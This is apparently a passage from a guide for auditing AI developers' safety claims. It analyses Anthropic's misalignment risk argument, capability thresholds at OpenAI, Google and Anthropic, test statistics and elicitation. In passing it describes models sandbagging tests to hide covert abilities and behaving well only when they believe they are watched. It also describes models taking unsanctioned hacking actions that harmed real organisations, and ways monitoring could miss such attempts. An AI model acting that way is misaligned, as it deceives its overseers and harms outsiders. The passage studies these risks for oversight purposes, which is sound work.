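The numbered claims supply ratings for the factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High (already observed) | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
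| Unknown and context-dependent | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz calls the division and the product "accounting identities", meaning they are true by definition, so they are not evidence that the risk is low. They still make the argument far easier to audit than a rating alone, because a critic has to say which factor is wrong.

He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. A model could be misaligned only when it is confident that it is not being tested, so it would behave well in every test and badly when it mattered.

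### How much rests on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which are the capabilities a model would need to deliberately evade Anthropic's oversight. The evidence is that the models do badly at reasoning in ways people can't follow, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively.

Several factors in the product depend on the claim, though the claim is not itself a factor. Anthropic has seen misaligned behavior in its models but no evidence of covert misalignment, and it rates the harm from known misalignment as low partly because of that absence. It also treats not having seen severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models as evidence that current ones lack it. Both inferences work only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims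 would fail if Claim 1 were false, and the first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

Claim 1 is also an inability claim about an AI actor, so it has every weakness described above, plus another. A model that was good at hiding what it can do might hide that ability too, by failing the tests on purpose. A failed test could therefore come from a model with weak covert capabilities, or possibly from one with very strong ones. Mowshowitz also raises this problem, but he thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now and expects it to become less true as models improve.

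When several factors depend on one claim, multiplying their average probabilities can understate the risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Claim 1 is true. If it is true, there is a 5% chance that a model has severe misalignment nobody has noticed, and a 5% chance that Anthropic then fails to prevent the harm. If it is false, both chances are 50%. Each chance averages 9.5% across the two cases, and multiplying these averages gives 0.9%. The correct answer is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.7%, three times as much. More than 90% of that risk comes from the case where Claim 1 is false.

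Mowshowitz makes the same point in words when he objects to Claim 6, which says that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if a model had such misalignment, Anthropic's detection must already have failed, so nobody should expect it to work well afterward.

Claim 3 has a related problem. Anthropic rates unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four arguments. Taken separately, two support "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these seem to overlap, because each at some point assumes that misbehavior would be visible.

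### Whether Anthropic would notice

Claim 5, that catastrophic harm is likely to be prevented, depends on monitoring. Anthropic argues that, for most threats from internal use, a misaligned model would have to make many attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors, and that Anthropic would catch at least one and respond.

This can be a strong argument. If Anthropic has a 30% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of 20. But if whatever hides one attempt hides all of them, the chance stays at 30%. Mowshowitz adds that an attempt would have to look different from the misbehavior Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

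Anthropic's searches of old transcripts give some evidence of how well it notices incidents. It found the three hacking incidents mentioned earlier by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else of similar or greater severity.

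These incidents are evidence against Claim 5, because a monitor that takes seven months to find an openly recorded attack might not find one in time to prevent the harm. The later search is more reassuring, though it relied on Claude to judge transcripts of Claude. The incidents are not evidence against Claim 1, because the models left records of what they did and Anthropic had not looked at them.

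### Whether eight pathways are enough

Anthropic's case for Claim 7, that its threat modeling is sufficient, is thin. The argument is essentially that its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, came up with eight pathways, and judged each one either unlikely or likely to be stopped. This is evidence that the list is sensible, but only weak evidence that it is complete, especially against an actor that may think of things people do not. Anthropic also relies on Claim 7 to argue that it would catch a model that copied itself out of the company, so a weakness in the claim weakens that argument too.

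Mowshowitz rejects the claim. He compares the pathways to the questions used to test a model, which are informative only if the developer did not prepare for them specifically. Anthropic chose eight pathways and then built defenses against them, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would handle others.

He also thinks the threat model focuses too much on intentional harm. It excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. By his account, most of the harm in the events at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. A model that corrupts safety research by accident could do as much damage as one that does so deliberately.

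Anthropic's own incidents fit the eight pathways poorly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to a security failure and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which partly excuses their behavior. AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the AISI transcripts when it published the August report. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they do not refute Claim 7. But a much larger attack by a model willing to harm outsiders to finish its task would not clearly fit any of the eight pathways.

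### The dispute over cyberattacks

This is one reason the omission of cyberattacks from the report's main threat models is contentious. As Mowshowitz understands it, Anthropic left them out because it considers them not catastrophic enough on their own. He sees the logic but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

A developer can legitimately leave out a harm for not being severe enough, provided the developer states the severity threshold. But "catastrophic" has no settled meaning that excludes cyberattacks. A cyberattack could plausibly do enough damage to pass SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and OpenAI's framework tracks cybersecurity as a separate category.

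In the report, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of cyber incidents. It treats a model's unauthorized attack on a real company as a sign that the model might sabotage safety research, but the report has no main threat model in which the attack itself is the harm.

How a developer classifies an incident can also determine which claim it counts against. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Under the letter's interpretation, the incidents are a problem for Anthropic's security and hardly affect the misalignment argument, whereas under the interpretation in Anthropic's own post about its security efforts, they affect both.

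### METR's review

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. These findings are compatible, because someone can think that current models are probably not capable of these eight kinds of sabotage without thinking that Anthropic's chain of claims proves it. An auditor should record the two judgments separately, because only the judgment about methodology bears on whether the published evidence supports the claim.

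The agreement about low risk deserves limited weight, because the October reviewers relied on Anthropic's report alone. When METR (2026) reviewed the February sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it also drew on the system card, outside research, its own measurements of the model, and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. The October reviewers started before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expected future reviews to have different terms.

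## Finding the threshold and the decision attached to it

A threat model identifies the capability that would matter. The next step is to find the level of that capability at which the developer would act.

Developers use the word "threshold" for several different things, which the example of a town behind a levee can illustrate. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. The town, for instance, may accept a 1% chance of flooding per year. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous and a stated response is required, and it corresponds to the top of the levee. An alert threshold is lower, like the river level at which officials start filling sandbags. Officials judge the river's height from a gauge upstream and treat a certain reading as a sign that the river has reached the top of the levee. Similarly, a developer takes a certain test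 score as a sign that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI calls such a score an "indicative threshold".

An auditor should look for both the score that serves as a threshold and the argument linking that score to the capability of concern. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. One test for this, TroubleshootingBench, measures how well a model identifies what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Its indicative threshold is 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with PhDs. That number is relevant only if troubleshooting is what holds novices back, which OpenAI calls a hypothesis, and if good written answers would help a novice in the laboratory.

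Numerical risk thresholds are harder to find. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, Google wants the risk at an "acceptable level", and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument", but none of them attaches a probability to these phrases.

### Three companies without a common scale

The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (April 2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

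| Threshold | Roughly what it means | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| OpenAI: Critical | The model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | The same, plus safeguards during development |
| Google: Tracked Capability Level | The model could contribute to significant harm | An assessment of residual risk, which Google must find acceptable before release |
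| Google: Critical Capability Level | The model could contribute to severe harm | The same, plus a safety case and a recommended level of security |
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical and biological weapons | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training | "ASL-3" protections or better, including filters, access controls and bug bounties |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | The model could stand in for scarce experts | Equally strong protections across more uses, and policy recommendations for governments |
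| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The model could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe | Regular reports on capabilities, behavior, monitoring and risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | The model could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, logging of AI development, and outside review |

OpenAI and Google set their "critical" thresholds for biology at different levels. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that help experts make novel threats, or that complete the whole job without people. Google's Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that help actors with low to medium resources, which is closer to OpenAI's High threshold. "Below critical" is therefore a stronger claim about biology from Google than from OpenAI.

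The lists of dangers differ too. Google has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. One of Google's thresholds for AI research is met when a model "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. A developer can confirm that only after the acceleration has begun, so an early warning matters more for this threshold than for others.

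The responses also differ in how firmly they bind the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* distinguishes the protections that Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do from those it only recommends to the whole industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. It commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for an expanded set of uses. Google can also accept less security than it recommends if it judges the existing level adequate, for instance because that level matches what other companies apply to similar models. An auditor who records the recommendation instead of the commitment will overstate what the developer has promised.

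### Four questions for the developer

For each threshold, an auditor should ask:

- Which result would show that the model has crossed it?
- Which result would show that it has not?
- Did the developer choose those results before seeing the model's scores?
- What does the developer have to do if the model crosses it?

In 2025 the three companies mostly did not say which results would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI judged that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats but were close to doing so. However, its o3 model scored near the maximum on one of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and it matched or beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of its High threshold. In cybersecurity, its Deep Research agent solved 70% of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI called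 this insufficient but did not say what score would have been sufficient.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities because it did not help consistently or completely with the key stages. The supporting numbers came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe even if it was stronger. The cybersecurity results were low enough to suggest safety, but DeepMind gave no threshold for those either.

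Anthropic ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in Claude Opus 4, although it mostly did not explain which tests that conclusion depended on or what the thresholds it gave for many of them meant. On three simulated networks, it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three.

OpenAI's Astra card is a clear improvement, at least for biology. It gives a numerical threshold for each test and the source of that number. The four tests for High came out as follows.

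| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

With refusals counted as successes, Astra was above three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. A reader can reproduce that reasoning, which they could not do for o3. But OpenAI did not say how many thresholds a model has to cross, so it is unclear whether two would have been enough.

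The improvement does not extend to every category. Astra found and fixed 78.05% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. OpenAI put this score below its indicative threshold for High in AI self-improvement but did not state the threshold in the accompanying text.

The other two companies' policies do not fill the gap. Google defines alert thresholds in its framework but does not publish their values. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It gave up prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are good reasons not to rely on one fixed set of tests for years, but weaker reasons not to write down, shortly before testing a particular model, what each result would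 mean.

### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

A result can also be inconclusive, neither ruling a capability in nor ruling it out. This happens often in tests of frontier models, so the developer's response to such a result matters a great deal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Without waiting for a final finding, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later, initially limiting its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

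A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI published no benchmark score that would have settled whether Astra met the threshold. Much of its evidence came from experts who supervised Astra without giving it ideas. In 29 hours, Astra built a working attack on a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

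This is impressive evidence, but the definition leaves room for argument about how many systems count as "many" and how hardened they must be. Irregular, a security lab that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used the same results to argue against it. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing caution, but outsiders can't be sure that the next ambiguous case will be decided the same way.

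The response was also partly improvised. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, the second version of the framework did not yet specify what a developer should do at Critical beyond the general requirement for safeguards. Crossing the threshold delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks but did not prevent the release. An auditor should not count OpenAI's two-week pause in some frontier training among these delays, because it followed the Hugging Face incident and had a different cause.

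A model reaches Google's Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness when, without further protections, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe, which seems right for a harm that would be hard to reverse.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it could do half of a certain kind of task. The developer tries 40 such tasks, the model passes 18, and the report puts the score of 45% "below the threshold". But 40 tasks are only a sample. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly

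> p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 45%, with an interval of about 30% to 60%. The interval contains the 50% threshold, so the test has not ruled out a true rate at that level. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would pass 18 or fewer of the 40 tasks about 32% of the time.

The developer could rule out 50% with this much confidence only if the model passed no more than 13 tasks, and could rule it in only if the model passed at least 27. Any result from 14 to 26 would be inconclusive. Adding tasks would narrow the interval slowly. If the score stayed at 45%, the developer would need about 380 tasks before the interval excluded 50%.

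Even zero successes may not rule out a dangerous success rate. By the 3/*n* rule from the charity donor records example, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 failures in a row, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 failures. Whether a 10% success rate is dangerous depends partly on how often an attacker can try again.

Astra's ProtocolQA result is borderline. It scored 45.37% on the 108-question test when refusals were counted as successes, against a threshold of 54%. With one attempt per question, the confidence interval would run from about 36% to 55%, so the threshold would fall just inside it. Averaging several attempts per question could narrow the interval. If refusals are counted as failures, the interval ends at about 51%, which rules the threshold out. How refusals were counted made no difference to OpenAI's decision, since OpenAI was already treating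 Astra as High, but it could determine the decision for a weaker model.

The result on the 41 research bugs is even less certain. The score of 78.05% is 32 out of 41, and its 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%. This interval uses the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples and which OpenAI uses elsewhere in the card. If the unstated threshold were 85%, the score would be below it, but the true rate could still be above it.

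These calculations assume that the tasks are independent and that the threshold is exact, and both assumptions usually make the result look more certain than it is. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of 52 protocols, so they provide less information than 156 unrelated questions would. The threshold of 36.4% is roughly the score of the third-best of 12 experts, and a different group of 12 could easily have moved it by several percentage points.

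### Margins for progress between tests

A model below a threshold today may cross it before anyone tests it again. The developer may train it further or give it better tools, and users may find better ways to prompt it. For this reason, Google sets alert thresholds that are supposed to flag when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment.

Suppose the dangerous level is again 50%, scores are rising by 5 points a month, and the next assessment is six months away. The model could gain 30 points by then, so the alert threshold should be 20%. Because of sampling error, the developer would want the model to pass no more than about 3 of 40 tasks to be reasonably confident that the true rate is under 20%. A reader who looked only at the 50% threshold might have been reassured by a model that passed 19 of the 40.

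The margin is hard to set because real scores do not rise this steadily. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, between current models and a dangerous capability. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were never designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. In 2024 the company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's abilities. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had encouraged frequent tests over thorough ones. The change may have improved each test, but a longer interval also requires a larger margin.

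An auditor can ask for the length of the interval, the progress the developer expects in that time, and the resulting margin. If a developer reports only that a model is "below the threshold", the claim covers the day of the test and perhaps not much longer.

### Thresholds that move

Developers also change the thresholds. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programs. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in that year's policy. According to the changelog, the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

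Under the current wording, the model must be able to substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. The model crosses the threshold if that team could use it to take a weapon from design to deployment without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

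There is a good case for revising thresholds, because companies wrote the early ones before anyone had seen models with these abilities, and some turned out to be badly placed. Anthropic's policy once automatically required stronger safeguards if a model could replicate itself. In 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint for further testing instead, because it had concluded that the ability did not warrant those safeguards at the levels it had originally considered. The new wording on weapons is also more concrete than "substantially uplift". It describes the team, the missing specialist and the finished job, so biologists could design a test around it.

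On the other hand, replacing a specialist is harder than helping one. A model could cut a weapons team's work from five years to one but still need the team's own specialist to check every design. It would add greatly to the danger without replacing anyone. This illustrates Mowshowitz's worry that expertise should not be the only scenario. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in thresholds that its models do not cross, and it can revise them when it already has a good idea of how its models perform. An outsider cannot tell from one clause of explanation whether Anthropic changed a threshold because it learned something or because the change was convenient.

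When a developer revises a threshold, an auditor should judge the model under both the old and new versions. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so an auditor can see what changed. If the model is below both thresholds, the revision does not affect the claim. If it is below only the new one, the developer needs to justify the change on grounds unrelated to that model's results, and the auditor should say so in the verdict.

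Alert thresholds can also change. If a model reaches one but Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level, Google may update the alert threshold as part of its response. That is reasonable if the threshold was set too low. But readers should be able to see each change, because a developer could otherwise keep raising the threshold unnoticed as its models improve.

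OpenAI may also change its thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. For Astra, at least, OpenAI kept its definition of Critical cybersecurity, using the same two conditions on August 7, when it could not rule them out, and in the system card on September 3.

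### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer shows which is more capable. A claim that a model lacks a capability needs a test that the model failed, so a saturated test cannot support such a claim. Passing a saturated test also does not prove that a model is dangerous, since the test is only a proxy.

OpenAI retired the two benchmarks it had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity for this reason. One of its newer tests, ExploitBench, had the same problem almost at once, because Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than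 its predecessor, so memory does not explain the whole result.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by then, and it kept its "low" rating for this risk with noticeably less conviction. In February, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research, but warned that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a sabotage risk report on the model, although its policy would have required a case about misalignment risks only after a model crossed the threshold. This is sensible, because the precaution no longer depends on a judgment that has become hard to make with confidence.

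The usual remedy is a harder test, but a model can fall back below a threshold on a harder test and still have the dangerous ability. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI kept one test, retired two and added three, and Astra scored below the thresholds on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. It consulted 14 outside experts on the three new tests, but it does not say whether it set the thresholds before it saw Astra's scores.

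Auditors should also be wary of low scores from the retired tests. On one test, which required models to pick out the protein that binds to a target, Astra scored 0% and its predecessor 7.6%. Against the old threshold of 30%, that would have looked like strong evidence of inability. But OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had inferred from a variable name that each set contained exactly one correct answer. When a more capable model does worse and the test leaks part of the answer, the score is poor evidence of either ability or inability in biology. If a developer has no better test, the auditor should record the capability as not ruled out.

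## Checking how hard the evaluators tried

A low score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Models also fail because they have no way to run code, run out of time, or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Someone who wants the model to succeed will fix such problems, so if the testers did not, their score understates what that person could get the model to do.

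By mid-2025, outsiders had found some very large gaps of this kind. Meta had run CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, and concluded from the low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defense. Other researchers repeated the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools, and on one test the score rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that. In the next version, Meta listed the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method.

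Anthropic scored two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.6 got 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, got 0.24. METR had already gotten 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6, so the difference between the two testers' scores for that model was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, but did not say how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation.

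Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to count several attempts and got about 0.72.

Critics picked these cases because they were bad, so the cases are a poor guide to the typical elicitation gap. But they do show that the gap can be big enough to reverse a conclusion about safety.

### What raises a score, and what to disclose

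McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. Its rules on elicitation make sense for other dangers too. A report gets partial credit for listing the testers' elicitation methods and full credit only for describing them in detail. The table mostly follows those rules, with some additions.

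| Method | Why it can help | What the report should disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better prompts | The model understands what the task requires | How the testers developed the prompts, with examples |
| Tools and agent software | The model can run code, look things up and keep track of its work | Each tool, the software, and anything withheld, such as internet access |
| Longer reasoning and larger budgets | The model can explore and correct mistakes | The limits on text, steps, time and money, and the scores at several limits |
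| Repeated attempts | One of them may succeed | The number of attempts, how the score combines them, and whether the model learned which were correct |
| Fixing format errors and early stopping | These failures have little to do with ability | How many failures had each cause, and which ones the testers fixed |
| Helpful-only versions | The model does not refuse | Which version took each test, how often it refused, and how its ability compares with the released model's |
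| Fine-tuning | The model gets extra training on similar tasks | The data, the method, and the scores before and after |

A developer may have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a working jailbreak could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement about them. Like Audit Cards, their standard grades only the reporting, so a detailed report of a weak effort could get full marks.

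Access to tools can greatly change how well a model performs. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, models scored near zero without tools on one family of tasks and about two-thirds with them. Yet reports have often been vague about tools. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind said it had blocked internet access during capture-the-flag tests for security reasons, but did not say which other tools the model had.

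Agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, is the program that connects a model to its tools and lets it work over many steps. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on both accuracy and cost. They concluded that in some cases, asking which agent software someone is running makes nearly as much sense as asking which model.

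Famous software is not necessarily better at this, though. An online critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that the software METR built to test models was almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) compared them and found that neither product beat its default software, at least for measuring Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. An auditor should therefore look for such a comparison rather than judge the software by its name.

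The training that removes refusals to produce a helpful-only version can also damage the model. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the version of OpenAI's o1 with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two of the company's chemical and biological tests. A developer can address this by testing both versions and relying on the higher score.

### Fine-tuning as a worst-case test

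Fine-tuning goes further than the other methods because the testers change the model itself. They train it on tasks similar to the dangerous one, usually after removing its refusals, and then test it again. This imitates an attacker who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because the developer published them or someone stole them. Fine-tuning may also stop the model from deliberately underperforming.

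A model's failure after good fine-tuning is some of the strongest evidence of inability a developer can offer. But a model trained on a hundred sloppy examples may learn nothing, and its unchanged score would look just like a real limit. A developer who claims "custom fine-tuning" should therefore also show that the training worked, for instance by reporting that the model improved on easier tasks of the same kind.

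How much a fine-tuning test matters depends on how the model is released. If anyone can download the weights, users will certainly fine-tune the model, so a claim that it can't do something has a serious gap without a fine-tuning test. If the weights stay secret and customers can't train the model, the fine-tuned score is closer to an upper limit on what users could achieve through ordinary misuse.

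### Repeated attempts

The arithmetic is the same as for repeated jailbreaks. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

A 10% chance of success per try becomes about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Even a 1% chance per try becomes about 10% in ten tries and 63% in a hundred.

The formula works for a single task but can be badly wrong for the average score on a benchmark. If a model that averages 10% has a 10% chance of solving each task, ten tries will raise its score to about 65%. If it instead always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, its score will stay at 10%. A reader who knows only the average cannot tell these cases apart, so the developer should report either the measured score for several attempts or the number of successes on each task.

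Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when the user can recognize a success and failed attempts have little consequence. Someone trying to break into a copy of a program on their own computer can see whether each attack works, and nobody else notices the failures. A novice in a laboratory has neither advantage. If a model writes ten protocols and only one would work, a novice who picks one at random has a 10% chance of success, the same as from asking the model once, and trying all ten could take months.

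Models also have trouble identifying their own correct answers. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found a persistent gap between producing a correct answer and choosing it as the final answer, which limited the benefit of parallel attempts.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of feedback by letting models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because any correct submission counted as solving the question. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They consider correctness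 feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, such as by running code or verifying a formal proof.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that somebody could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. This argument differs from the one about users who can retry, and it applies even to the novice with ten protocols.

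By 2025, Anthropic was reporting single-attempt scores on the kind of software benchmark it had meant the rule to cover, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gave models one attempt at AI research tasks. Critics objected that in real work people often get several attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs. They seem to be right about AI research, since a researcher can run ten versions of a program and see which is fastest. But a single-attempt score is appropriate when one failure would end the attack, for example if a rogue model's first mistake would alert the staff.

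Auditors should also check that the threshold and the score are based on the same number of attempts. If a developer sets a threshold of 50% and allows one attempt, a model with a 20% chance of solving each task scores well below it. With ten attempts, the same model would score about 89%.

### Larger budgets

Testers limit how long a model can work on a task, usually by setting a maximum number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Until recently the limit hardly mattered for difficult tasks, because models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. That has changed, and some of the best measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute.

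AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cybersecurity task, measured in an expert's working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, progress looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A developer that keeps using the same small budget may therefore miss more capability with each new model.

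Small token budgets understate a model's ability most on long tasks, which are the ones that matter most. AISI found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. In one AISI test, a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

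The effect is far from universal. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI raised the budgets on five public benchmarks outside cybersecurity and averaged the gains across six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Their budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
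| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain, with margins of error of about 11 and 10 points, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The small software gains are less reassuring than they look because they are measured from a token budget already at the top of the typical range. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator using a budget near the bottom of the typical range would have missed most of that improvement.

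Cost is a weak reason for giving a model a small token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. The cost grows quickly for the hardest tasks, though, because each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by only about the same number of percentage points.

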